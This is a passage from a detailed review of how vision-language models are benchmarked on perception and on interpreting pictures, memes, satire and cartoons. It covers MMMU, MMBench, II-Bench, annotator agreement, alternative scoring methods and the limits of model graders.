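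On the strict measure, the nine best models also scored lower on families with pictures (64% to 89%) than on families without them (83% to 97%). Claude Fable 5.2, itself one of the 18 models, classified 73% of all wrong answers as errors of perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. No people validated this classification, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated it and got 72%, agreeing with Fable on the cause in 84% of cases. The 73% reflects weak models more than strong ones, since the two weakest produced nearly a third of the wrong answers.

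The difference between this 73% and the 22.8% that Yuan and colleagues found for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes largely from the questions. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that need little knowledge or calculation, so a strong model has few other ways to fail. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and did well on counting and reading text in images, where models were weak.

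Questions about scientific images also require knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 such tasks, and a model passes one only if it is right on all three runs. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 64%, compared with its 89% on MMMU-Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved 45% on all three runs and Astra 63%.

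Here the models can also run code to crop, enlarge and measure the image, so they can look again for details they missed, but this doesn't always help. One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot on a gel, a sheet on which proteins separate by size. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed it 20 times and drew reference lines, but it appears to have measured the printed label and its arrow instead of the spot, and got the wrong range.

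### One ability or several?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number and finds that this number predicts its scores on most benchmarks well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examines 156 language models on ten common benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. The two studies mainly tested language models, so they don't settle whether seeing is part of the same ability.

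*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the scores of 45 vision-language models across document tasks. The average correlation between scores on two different tasks was 0.66, where 0 would mean that they are unrelated. With each model's general ability held constant, as measured by its average on the remaining tasks, the correlation dropped to 0.09, though it was 0.38 for tasks of the same family. So a model that is better overall will probably be better on any given task, but among models that are equally good overall, a strong result on one task barely helps predict the result on another.

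*DatBench* compared broader skills, again using small models with at most about 10 billion parameters. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on visual maths. Maths and spatial reasoning had a correlation of −0.19, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models. This suggests that, at least for small models, MMMU-Pro is more like a maths test than a spatial reasoning test.

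Individual models show the same split. On MMGist, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, scored 57.6% on perception, against 58.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and beat GPT-5 by ten points on spatial understanding. On expert knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B scored 32.7% and GPT-5 scored 60.9%. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max were within a point of each other on MMMU-Pro in Vals AI's tests, but on HumanSightBench's questions about recognising objects, actions and colors, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 70.1%. Su and colleagues resized the pictures for Qwen but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison is less exact, but picture size is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

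Differences in general ability are easiest to see when a table includes both weak and strong models, because the strong ones are better at nearly everything. The dozen models at the top of the MMMU-Pro table differ little in general ability, so someone choosing one of them to count cells or read a wiring diagram will learn more from a small test on their own pictures than from the ranking.

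## Which kinds of understanding do the general benchmarks leave out, and why?

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024) argued in *II-Bench* that ScienceQA, MMMU and similar tests neglect two important skills: understanding the emotion in a picture and working out its deeper meaning. They built II-Bench to test these. They also claimed that the general benchmarks mainly measure what a model knows or whether it recognises simple things in a picture, and leave logic and reasoning untested.

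Their paper supports this by citing Chen and colleagues, who found that models can answer some items without the picture. That is a different problem, because an item can require its picture without testing understanding of emotion or meaning. People who introduce a new test also have a reason to stress what the old ones lack. Yue and colleagues did so in the MMMU paper, describing most earlier benchmarks as focused on common sense and everyday knowledge. But the benchmarks' categories and many of their questions are public, so anyone can check what they leave out.

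### What MMMU asks about art, history and people

MMMU is the best place to look for interpretive questions because it includes subjects in which students learn to interpret pictures. Seven of its subjects could include such questions, and together they have 1,776 test items, about 17% of the total.

| Subject | Test items | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 231 | Which photograph shows a "panning blur"? |
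| Art theory | 429 | Who was the patron of this building? |
| Design | 169 | Which features make this dining area feel like a room within a room? |
| History | 278 | What could a historian learn from these tables of buried coins? |
| Literature | 112 | Which statement fits the title "Ancestor"? |
| Sociology | 252 | What did the man in this picture consider the root of everything social? |
| Psychology | 305 | Which reward schedule is this rat on? |

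These questions are typical. MMMU's published examples include 19 items from the seven subjects. Fourteen ask for things like a fact, a technique or what a chart shows, and only three ask what a picture is meant to convey.

One of the three shows a small boy, painted in grey, pulling a rickshaw in which two adults in full color are taking a selfie. The question is which theme the colors help to convey, and the options are the inequities of societies, the innocence of youth, the conveniences of technology and the threat of climate change. The question is about implied meaning, and GPT-4V got it right, but it is easy because none of the wrong options is a serious alternative.

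The other two have doubtful answer keys. The key for the cartoon is "savior", but GPT-4V's answer, "imperialist", is defensible. The key for the abstract painting contradicts its own explanation. Someone can find an error in a calculus key by redoing the calculation, but can't check an interpretation of a painting that way.

Two more of the 19 items involve mood. One asks which feature a painting lacks, and treats "horror and despair" as something it plainly shows. The other shows a frightening scene and asks which term fits it. The correct answer is listed as "common elements in horror stories", but another option, "literary elements in horror", seems just as good.

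If three in 19 were typical, the test set would have about 280 questions about implied meaning, or less than 3% of the total. Nineteen examples are too few for a firm estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true number could be anywhere from 60 to 700, and the researchers instead chose them as illustrations. But if 280 is roughly right, a model could miss all of these questions and lose less than three points from its overall score.

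Few of MMMU's pictures are of the kinds that usually carry an implied meaning. In the test set, 453 items have paintings, 131 have comics or cartoons, 57 have posters and 10 have advertisements, together about 6% of the total. GPT-4V scored 75.9% on the paintings and 68.7% on the comics and cartoons, compared with 55.7% overall. It could have scored higher on these because most of the questions ask who painted something or when, or because it interpreted the pictures well. MMMU doesn't report a separate score for interpretive questions, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

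### Emotion, style and memes in the general suites

MMBench covers emotion better than II-Bench's criticism suggests. One of its 20 abilities is "image emotion", which Liu and colleagues define as determining the emotion an image conveys overall, such as cold, cheerful, sad or oppressive. Each ability has at least 125 of the 3,217 items, so emotion makes up roughly a twentieth of the test. Emotion also appears under other abilities, as in a "future prediction" question that asks whether a person is about to cry, laugh or get mad.

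These questions cover only the overall mood or the next reaction, which belong to the first of Panofsky's three levels, and not why the picture is sad or what the sadness is meant to convey. Liu and colleagues reported that the models of the time were weak at judging image quality, reading charts and diagrams, and understanding spatial relationships, but they did not list emotion as a weakness.

Two other abilities are "image style", which means telling a photograph from a painting or a CT scan, and "image topic", which means telling a landscape from a portrait or a close-up. Neither involves interpretation, although their names suggest it.

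MMBench does have at least one question about implied meaning. It asks what a picture "wants to express", and the options are to care for green plants, care for the earth, stay positive or work hard. MMBench files this question under reading text in images, along with one about what a billboard means. A model that is good at interpreting posters will therefore score slightly higher on reading text, and the score won't show why.

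General benchmarks also leave out cultural understanding. MMBench has a Chinese version, but GPT-4 translated it from the English one and people checked the translation, so both versions have the same questions about the same pictures. Comparing the scores shows whether a model can work in Chinese, but not whether it knows what a Chinese viewer would see in a picture. No model that scored above 70% in English lost more than about two points in Chinese.

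SEED-Bench has 12 categories, none of them for emotion, style or meaning. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe it as a test of fine spatial detail, actions over time and counting. This focus follows from how Li and colleagues generated the image questions, using machine-written descriptions of the pictures. Its successor, *SEED-Bench-2* (2023), has 27 categories, including one for understanding internet memes, which the paper says often involve humour, sarcasm or cultural references.

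MME has subtasks on artworks and film posters, but these test whether a model can identify the work. ScienceQA includes some questions about persuasion, such as one about an advertisement with a dog.

Newer collections haven't filled the gap. Yuan and colleagues sorted the 18 benchmarks in MMGist into seven categories, and none is for meaning, emotion or culture. A few art questions from MMMU may remain under "expert knowledge", but MMGist's filters removed most of MMMU's items.

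Specialised tests of implied meaning were also rare when II-Bench appeared. In a 2024 survey of 200 benchmarks, Li and colleagues counted grasping "the meaning and emotions conveyed by images" as part of basic perception and understanding, but they listed only three tests under implied meaning. One was II-Bench itself, and another was about facial expressions.

The criticism is right about deeper meaning, which the general benchmarks test only in scattered items that aren't scored separately. It is partly right about emotion, because MMBench tests mood but little else about emotion. The claim that the benchmarks don't assess reasoning is wrong. Many MMMU items require several steps of calculation, and "logic reasoning" is one of MMBench's six groups of abilities. GPT-4V scored lowest on that group, at 63.6%.

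### Why test-makers avoid interpretive questions

MMMU leaves out the interpretation of art because it relies on exam questions that come with answers. Yue and colleagues required each question to be unambiguous and told collectors to avoid questions with very long answers. These rules kept the art exam questions that test facts but excluded the essays in which art history students usually show that they can interpret a painting.

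Quality checks can also remove questions that have more than one defensible answer. For MMBench, five vision-language models answered every item, and if none of them got it right consistently, a person checked whether the question or its options were ambiguous or wrong. MMGist's rules flagged an item if the models' most common answer had less than half of the votes, or less than one and a half times as many as the second most common. People made the final decision in both cases. These are sensible ways to find mistakes in a maths test, but a question about a painting that supports two readings can look just like a faulty item, and a reviewer whose job is to remove ambiguity has good reason to delete it.

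Free-form interpretations are also expensive to grade, because people have to read and judge each one, while a program can compare thousands of answers with a key in seconds. Liu and colleagues made MMBench multiple-choice partly for this reason. They argued that paying annotators after every experiment is expensive and that a different group of annotators may not reproduce the result. Tests that rely on human judges therefore tend to be small. Their example, OwlEval, has 82 open questions, few enough that chance typically moves a score of around 60% by about five points.

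### What happens when viewers disagree

The hardest problem is that people interpret the same picture differently. Suppose ten people choose the emotion that a painting of an empty beach conveys. Six say melancholy, three say calm and one says fear. A test-maker who needs one answer will mark melancholy as correct.

Three things follow from that choice:

1. A typical viewer scores 60%, because six of the ten viewers agree with the key.
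2. A model that answers "melancholy" every time scores 100%.
3. A model that answers as the viewers did, with melancholy 60% of the time, calm 30% and fear 10%, scores only 60%.

A model that always gives the majority answer ignores the reactions of four in ten viewers, yet on a test made up of such pictures it would appear to understand emotion far better than people do.

The total variation distance measures how far a model's answers are from the viewers' answers. It is half the sum of the differences between the two shares for each answer. For the model that always says melancholy, the differences are 0.4 for melancholy, 0.3 for calm and 0.1 for fear, which add up to 0.8, so the distance is 0.4. This means 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the viewers'. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means the model and the viewers have no answers in common.

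This matters if the question asks what the picture expresses, because the answer key then treats a majority opinion as fact. If the question instead asks which emotion most viewers would name, melancholy is correct and the model deserves 100%.

Some interpretive questions divide people much less. II-Bench also gives each question one correct answer and five distractors, and people answered about 90% of the questions correctly on average. This is partly because of how the pictures were chosen, since fewer than 2,000 of the 20,150 collected were kept. A single correct answer can work for a poster with a clear message, but it works badly for a picture of an empty beach.

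### How to measure agreement

Before choosing an answer key, a test-maker can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who independently label the same item choose the same label. The simplest measure is the share of pairs who agree. The six viewers who said melancholy form 15 agreeing pairs and the three who said calm form three, so 18 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten viewers agree, or 40%.

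Some of that agreement is luck. Kappa corrects for it in the same way that a multiple-choice score can be corrected for guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often annotators use each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 pictures and agree on 90. If each uses "sad" and "calm" equally often, they would agree on about 50 pictures by chance, and kappa is (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.8. If each calls 90 pictures "neutral" and 10 "sad", they would agree on about 82 by chance, and kappa is only (90 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.44. Kappa is lower in the second case because labelling at random in the same proportions would have produced nearly as much agreement.

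This affects real tests of emotion, because their labels are often uneven. In II-Bench, 57% of the pictures are neutral, 29% are negative and 14% are positive. Two people labelling at random in these proportions would agree on about 43% of the pictures. If two annotators agreed on 70%, kappa would be only about 0.47.

With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of annotators. The kappa for the beach picture depends on the rest of the test. If the viewers used eight emotions equally often across all the pictures, they would agree by chance 12.5% of the time, and 40% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.31.

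A low kappa may reflect careless annotators, vague labels (such as melancholy versus sadness), or a picture that supports several readings, and the score alone doesn't distinguish among these causes. Better instructions fix the first two problems but not the third. A high kappa doesn't prove that the answer key is right, either. Ten students from one university may all agree on what a gesture means, while viewers in another country may all agree on something else.

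### Ways to score without one right answer

Test-makers can accept several answers, compare the model's answers with the distribution of human answers, use a rubric, or have another model judge the response. This table applies the first two methods to the beach painting, alongside the single answer key. The middle column uses VQA's rule, which gives an answer full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it.

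| The model's answers | Single key | Several accepted answers | Distance from the viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "melancholy" | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Always "calm" | 0% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Always "fear" | 0% | 33% | 0.9 |
| Always "joy" | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Same mix as the viewers | 60% | 93% | 0 |

Accepting several answers is much fairer to people, since someone who answers like the ten viewers would score about 93% on average. But "calm" then gets the same mark as "melancholy", although half as many viewers chose it, and a wrong answer can get a third of a mark because one careless annotator gave it. Guessing also scores higher. With eight emotions to choose from, random answers would average 29% under this rule, compared with 12.5% under a single key.

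**Matching the spread of human answers.** The distance between a model's spread of answers and people's separates all five models in the table, but measuring it well takes many viewers. If the true split in the population were 60, 30 and 10%, the answers of ten people would still be about 0.15 away from it on average by chance, so even a perfect model would look imperfect. Test-makers also need a spread of answers from the model, either from repeated tries or from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Those probabilities show how sure the model is of its answer, not how much it expects people to disagree. A model that matches people closely will also match their mistakes.

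A rubric lists the points that a good answer should contain. For the cartoon of the elephant and the donkey sawing through their branch, it might give one point for naming the two parties, one for noticing that both will fall and one for concluding that they are destroying what holds them both up. This rewards partial understanding and lets the model use its own words. But the rubric's author still has to choose an interpretation, and an original reading that the author didn't think of would get no points. A long answer that mentions everything in the picture could also pick up points by accident.

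Language models can judge thousands of free-form answers cheaply. In MMBench, Liu and colleagues used one for a simpler job, deciding which option a loosely worded reply meant. On a sample of about 420 replies that a matching rule couldn't assign to an option, GPT-4 chose the same option as people 91.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 85%.

The researchers also tried this on 1,000 questions from GQA, an older VQA test with short answers. Under exact matching, the model Flamingo scored 33.6%, 11 points above MiniGPT-4's 22.4%. The gap nearly disappeared when GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rated how close each answer was to the key on a scale from 1 to 5, with scores of 2.75 and 2.74. This method gave credit to answers in different words, such as "bicycle" when the key was "bike".

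Judging whether "bicycle" means "bike" is much easier than judging whether an interpretation of a painting is good. A model judge can either compare the interpretation with a reference, which brings back the single answer key, or rely on its own interpretation. In the second case it may favour models that interpret the painting as it does, especially if they learned from similar data. Using several judges reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the audit by Yuan and colleagues, human experts still reviewed every item that the five model judges had flagged as faulty. That is a good safeguard, but it brings back much of the human work that a model judge was supposed to save.

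### Does a general test have to cover everything?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these questions out. Yue and colleagues aimed to test college-level expertise, and they warned that college exams are not the only tasks a general AI should handle. A few hundred interpretive questions would also barely affect an average dominated by diagrams and tables, while a specialised test can use more viewers for each picture and account for their disagreements in its scoring.

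This defence works well for ScienceQA and MMMU, which specify the subjects they cover, but less well for tests that are presented as general. The MMBench paper's subtitle is a question about whether a model is an "all-around player", and MMGist's subtitle describes it as a "comprehensive" benchmark. Someone who reads that a model scored 90% on such a test could easily conclude that it understands pictures, including what they are meant to communicate.

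That conclusion would be safe if models that did well on the tested skills also did well on the others. But among models of similar overall ability, even scores on different document tasks barely predict one another. There is no obvious reason why skill at reading charts should predict skill at interpreting cartoons any better, so cartoon interpretation has to be tested directly.

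## Can models work out what a picture implies?

II-Bench, Liu and colleagues' test of implied meaning, began with 20,150 pictures from illustration websites. A program first compared the pictures pixel by pixel and removed copies and near-copies. The researchers then used text recognition to measure how much of each picture was writing and dropped those with too much, so that the message had to come mainly from the drawing. Finally, people discarded pictures with no metaphor or other implied meaning. The finished test has 1,222 pictures.

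Fifty undergraduates from different disciplines collected and labelled the pictures. For each one, they wrote an explanation of what it implies and one to three questions. Of the 1,434 questions, 1,399 form the test set, and the other 35 are used as worked examples and for tuning. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score 16.7% on average.

Most of the pictures in II-Bench are about daily life (42%), society (33%), psychology (10%), art (6%) or the environment (4%), and the rest fall under "others". About four fifths are illustrations, comics or memes. The students found a metaphor in 955 of the pictures, symbolism in 236, contrast in 226, exaggeration in 191 and personification in 108, and a picture can have several of these labels. They rated 58% of the pictures easy and only 11% hard, so the benchmark mostly tests whether models understand messages that its makers found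 easy.

### One comic and its tempting answers

In *Let Androids Dream*, Zhang and Niu (2025) work through a comic about a princess and a frog. The comic comes from a set they selected from II-Bench and its Chinese counterpart. The correct answer is that fairy-tale stories don't always translate to reality.

- **Perception:** find the princess, the frog and a heart symbol, and see that the princess accepts the frog.
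- **Knowledge:** in the fairy tale, a princess turns a frog into a prince.
- **Reasoning:** the comic sets up that story and then departs from it for a joke, so it is about the expectations that fairy tales create.

A model that reasoned step by step chose the distractor that princesses can transform frogs, because it recognised the tale and took the comic to be retelling it. A model that answered directly chose the distractor that love is not all-powerful, after focusing on the princess and her acceptance of the frog.

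The second distractor is harder to rule out than the first. The fairy tale that fails to come true is about the power of love, so a reader could reasonably say that the comic shows love's limits. To get the item right, a test-taker has to sense that the intended answer is the lesson about fairy tales.

### Scores since 2024

When II-Bench came out in June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-MAX scored highest of 20 models, with 74.8%. The best open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, was a point behind. People averaged 90.3%, and the best person scored 98.2%. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 80.9%, according to Liu and colleagues' leaderboard.

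The paper reports that models did worse on art and psychology, which it attributes to abstract content. In its results, 19 of the 20 models did score below their own overall average on psychology, but 14 of the 20 scored above theirs on art. People also did worst on psychology (86.6%), so those questions are probably harder for everyone.

The researchers also sorted a sample of GPT-4V's errors by type. It had misunderstood the metaphor in 36% of them. In another 32%, it had misread or overlooked a detail, which is a failure of perception rather than interpretation. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference overall, though GPT-4o gained about three points and LLaVA-1.6-34B lost almost 14. Many step-by-step replies named no option or several, which counted as wrong. Stating the picture's mood in the prompt raised most models' scores slightly.

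Progress on the full test since then looks slow. In Zhang and Niu's tests, InternVL3-78B, an open model from 2025, scored 78.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, scored 81.0%, no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But other companies' models may have improved more. On 50 pictures that Zhang and Niu selected from II-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 84%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%.

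These figures are rough because each question is worth two points, and luck can move a score by 11 to 13 points in either direction. The researchers also tested the newest models through a third-party service on which GPT-4o scored 52%, down from 74% in their original test. If the service lowered other models' scores too, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score is even higher. The best models of 2026 would therefore very likely beat 81% on the full test.

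### Knowledge that models have but don't use

Zhang and Niu suspected that models often know the background a picture requires but fail to bring it to bear. Their method has three steps:

1. The model describes the picture and condenses the description into seven keywords that cover its mood, subject and rhetorical devices.
2. It writes five questions about what the combination of elements could mean. It answers each one from its own knowledge or, if it rates its confidence as low, with a web search.
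3. It keeps the three most relevant answers, condenses them, and interprets the picture with their help.

This raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, from 63.5% to 81.2% on the full test. On the 50-picture subset, the first and third steps alone raised it from 44% to 68%, and the second step added six more points. Much of the gain therefore came without outside information.

The separate steps seem to matter more than the instructions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, scored 46% without the instructions and 43.3% when the researchers put them all into a single prompt. With separate steps and no search, it scored 54.7%.

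Another approach is to train models on implied meaning. In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn II-Bench's human-written explanations into 14,099 true-or-false statements, about ten per item, and rewarded models for judging them correctly. On a test of 50 pictures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 58% and the original LLaVA-1.5 scored 0%.

The researchers call this a severe deficiency, but the scoring was probably strict. Random guessing would get about half of true-or-false statements right, and every reported score is a multiple of 2%. This suggests that a model got credit for a picture only if it judged all its statements correctly. Under that rule, a model that judged 95% of individual statements correctly would score only about 60%.

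The same paper reports that this training improved the models' visual reasoning in general. The largest MetaphorStar model gained an average of 2.9 points across ten reasoning benchmarks, but more than half of that came from a 16.2-point gain on MMMU. Before training, this model had scored 33.6% on MMMU, well below its two smaller versions (42.0% and 42.3%), so that first measurement was probably faulty. Its average gain on the other nine benchmarks was about 1.4 points.

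### Getting the joke

The New Yorker prints a cartoon without a caption every week and invites readers to supply one. Editors pick three finalists from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks based on 704 cartoons.

In the matching task, the model gets a cartoon and five captions and has to choose the one written for it. One cartoon shows people with enormous mugs, and the right caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A reader has to notice the mugs' size and then infer that so much coffee needs a whole cow's worth of milk.

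The distractors are finalists from other contests, so all five captions are good jokes. The researchers balanced them so that the captions alone did not reveal the answer, and a model trained only on the captions scored 19.4%, about the same as guessing. Few of the benchmarks described so far pass this check as clearly. People scored 94.0%, but the only people tested were two of the researchers and someone familiar with the project. The best model that saw the cartoons scored 62.3%.

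GPT-4 scored 84.5% in this study, working from written descriptions instead of the cartoons. This overstates what it could do alone, because the people who wrote the descriptions had also noted what was odd about each scene, and spotting the oddity is a large part of getting the joke.

**Ranking.** The model gets two captions for the same cartoon, a finalist and an ordinary entry, and has to pick the better one. When the finalist was the editors' choice, people were right 64.6% of the time and a model that saw only the captions was right 64.5% of the time, so that version of the task is a poor measure of how well a model understands cartoons. The version that used the crowd's favourites was a better test. People picked the favourite 83.7% of the time, GPT-4 73.3% and the caption-only model 59.4%.

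Later studies changed how hard the choice is. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) mixes one of a contest's ten top-rated captions with captions ranked 1,000th to 1,009th and has models pick the funniest. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) compares captions from different tiers of the crowd's ranking and reports that language models reached expert level after training on a small set of human judgments. Both use written descriptions of the cartoons, so neither tests whether a model can find the joke in the drawing itself.

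In the explanation task, the model has to say why the caption is funny. One of the researchers wrote most of the 651 reference explanations. Three crowd workers chose between a human explanation and a model's without knowing which was which. They preferred the human one to GPT-4's in 67.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

The judges often disagreed (their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.21). Still, all three preferred the human explanation for 39 of the 130 cartoons and GPT-4's for only eight. Random choices would have produced about 16 of each.

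GPT-4 usually lost because it misunderstood the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says, "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took "modern architecture" to mean the hole, but it refers to the cave.

### Satire by contrast

Some pictures make their point by putting two scenes side by side. In one example, the first half shows a phone with the message "wish you were here", and the other half shows the sender sitting on a toilet. Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *YesBut*, collected 283 such pictures from a social media account. They had an image generator redraw the halves as stick figures and combined old and new halves, which gave 2,547 pictures.

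A graduate student labelled the new combinations, and 1,463 of them no longer worked as satire. The first task was to tell these from the 1,084 that did. No model got more than 57.0% right, and calling every picture "not satirical" would have scored 57.4%.

The paper reports that a small model called Kosmos-2 had the best F1 score, which combines the share of satirical pictures a model finds with the share of its "satirical" labels that are correct. But Kosmos-2's accuracy of 42.56% and F1 of 59.71% are exactly what a model would get by labeling every picture satirical. GPT-4V's scores imply that it labeled about 64% of the satirical pictures satirical, but also about 51% of the others.

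This is a poor result, but the task is also strange. Every non-satirical picture is a redrawn joke that no longer works, so a model has to detect that a stick figure lacks whatever made the original funny. The two halves of the images also differ in drawing style, which is less common in real satire.

The test on real photographs is easier to interpret. The researchers collected 119 satirical photographs on the same theme and asked models whether each was satirical and why it was funny.

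| Model | Called it satirical | Explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 93.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| Kosmos-2 | 66.4% | 10.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 52.9% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA | 18.5% | 22.7% |

All 119 photographs were satirical, so models that readily say yes score higher in the first column. The second column is more useful, and even GPT-4V explained fewer than half of the photographs correctly.

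*SatireDecoder* (2025), a method for interpreting such pictures, uses YesBut on the grounds that satire without captions is harder than a cartoon with one. It describes the pictures as having no textual clues, but Nandy and colleagues themselves counted only 53% with no writing beyond the "yes" and "but" labels.

### Newer tests of humour and memes

These results are from 2024 or earlier. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open models and GPT-4o on seven existing tests. This table shows the five tests with a human baseline, which comes from each test's original paper.

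| Task | Best open model | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a caption to a New Yorker cartoon | 61.8% | 82.3% | 94.0% |
| Choose the moral of a contrasting comic (YesBut-v2) | 84.7% | 80.4% | 91.3% |
| Choose a title for the comic (YesBut-v2) | 83.3% | 80.6% | 97.5% |
| Fill in a blank about a meme (MemeQA) | 60.4% | 59.6% | 81.9% |
| Say whether an image is humorous (HumorDB) | 74.7% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
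| Name the hero, villain or victim in a meme (ExHVV) | 80.0% | 74.8% | 81.0% |

(YesBut-v2 uses comics of the same kind as Nandy and colleagues' test but comes from a different group.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that interpretation is the main weakness of current models and that recognition is easier. Models do tend to trail people by more on interpretation. But on one recognition task, detecting dark humour with a yes or no, the top score was only 66.4%, lower than GPT-4o's score for choosing among five captions.

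The models also don't represent the state of the art. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the open models has more than 38 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models of 2026 would probably do better. The table shows how far mid-sized open models are behind people. Two of the open models scored about 13% on counting characters in manga, where every other model scored above 85%, which looks like a fault in the set-up.

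Longer reasoning did not reliably help. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B beat the ordinary version by 17 points on dark humour but trailed it by 12 on MemeQA. *Towards Faithful Reasoning in Comics for Small MLLMs* (2026) suggests one possible cause. In one example, a cartoon shows devices getting thinner and more advanced while their user's posture and health get worse, implying that modern technology keeps people sitting down. A small model using the usual reasoning method settled too early on a single plausible clue, such as more modern devices or greater comfort, and missed the comparison between the two trends.

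*Humor in Pixels* (2025) found a similar failure with online comics. GPT-4o could put the panels in the right order and read the text but still fail to connect them to the joke.

### Choosing a meaning and stating one

Nearly all of these scores come from multiple-choice questions. Zhang and Niu also had models write out each picture's meaning. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the students' explanation and graded it from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results for the 50 II-Bench pictures.

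| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer (1 to 5) | Tested through the third-party service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 3.06 | yes |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 84% | 3.80 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 3.12 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 3.82 | no |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 3.64 | no |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72% | 1.56 | no |
| InternVL3-78B | 70% | 3.42 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 3.56 | no |

Models often rank differently in the two columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at multiple choice but second from last on free answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was worst at multiple choice but wrote better answers than four of the others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did about as well as InternVL3-78B on multiple choice but wrote far worse answers. MetaphorStar suggests that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had been trained too much on multiple-choice questions. But with Zhang and Niu's three steps, its free-answer score rose to 3.62,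 so it could evidently interpret many of the pictures when prompted differently.

Tests with web search give the clearest evidence that models can get better at choosing an answer without getting better at stating one. Zhang and Niu gave three systems ordinary search tools and tested each in English and Chinese. Multiple-choice accuracy rose in five of the six cases, but free answers got worse in most cases and improved only slightly, if at all, in the others. With search, GPT-4o's English accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, while its free-answer score fell from 2.94 to 2.88. Zhang and Niu suggest that facts about the things in a picture can help a model rule out wrong options without explaining how those things fit together.

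A model can rule out some of II-Bench's wrong answers without seeing the picture. One such answer is that princesses can transform frogs. Few cartoonists would draw a comic to make that point, so a model can reject it by favoring answers that state a general lesson.

### Can a model grade an interpretation?

The free-answer scores also have problems, starting with the grader, GPT-4o. Sixteen PhD students and researchers graded a sample of the replies, and GPT-4o's grade was within one point of their average for 95.7% of those replies. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because a grader that gave every reply a 3 would meet it whenever the human average was between 2 and 4. Zhang and Niu say their check supports only coarse comparisons.

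GPT-4o also graded its own answers along with the other models'. On the full II-Bench it scored 3.86 for free answers, above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.62), although it was eight points behind Claude on multiple choice. GPT-4o may write better interpretations, or it may give higher grades to its own style.

Models were instructed to be concise and not to describe the picture, but the top grade is for replies that also cover its details, mood and rhetorical devices comprehensively. A correct one-sentence reply could lose marks for being as brief as the prompt asked.

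Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in the MetaphorStar experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two ways, by imitating long worked answers and by rewarding correct true-or-false judgments:

| Training | Multiple choice | Free answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 2.34 |
| Imitating worked answers | 28% | 3.34 |
| Rewarding correct judgments | 74% | 3.22 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 28% | 3.66 |

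The version with the best free answers was among the worst at multiple choice. The researchers say that imitation produced wordy replies that mixed several views, some contradictory, which the grader wrongly scored as deep. Alternatively, the written answers may really have been better, and imitation may have mainly damaged the model's ability to choose an option. Only human graders could decide between these explanations.

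*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) lists 499 elements that explanations of its cartoons must contain. An automatic grader checks whether each one is present, which leaves less room for rewarding style. The grader agreed with people 92% of the time and was slightly lenient. Models get a detailed description instead of the cartoon, so the test separates interpretation from perception.

A model can also explain a cartoon fluently but miss the joke. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) trains models on the steps of a joke, from what is odd about the scene to how the caption makes sense of it. Before the full training, its model would identify a theme, such as a therapy session, and write about it at length without connecting it to what made the scene strange.

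### Who decides what a picture means?

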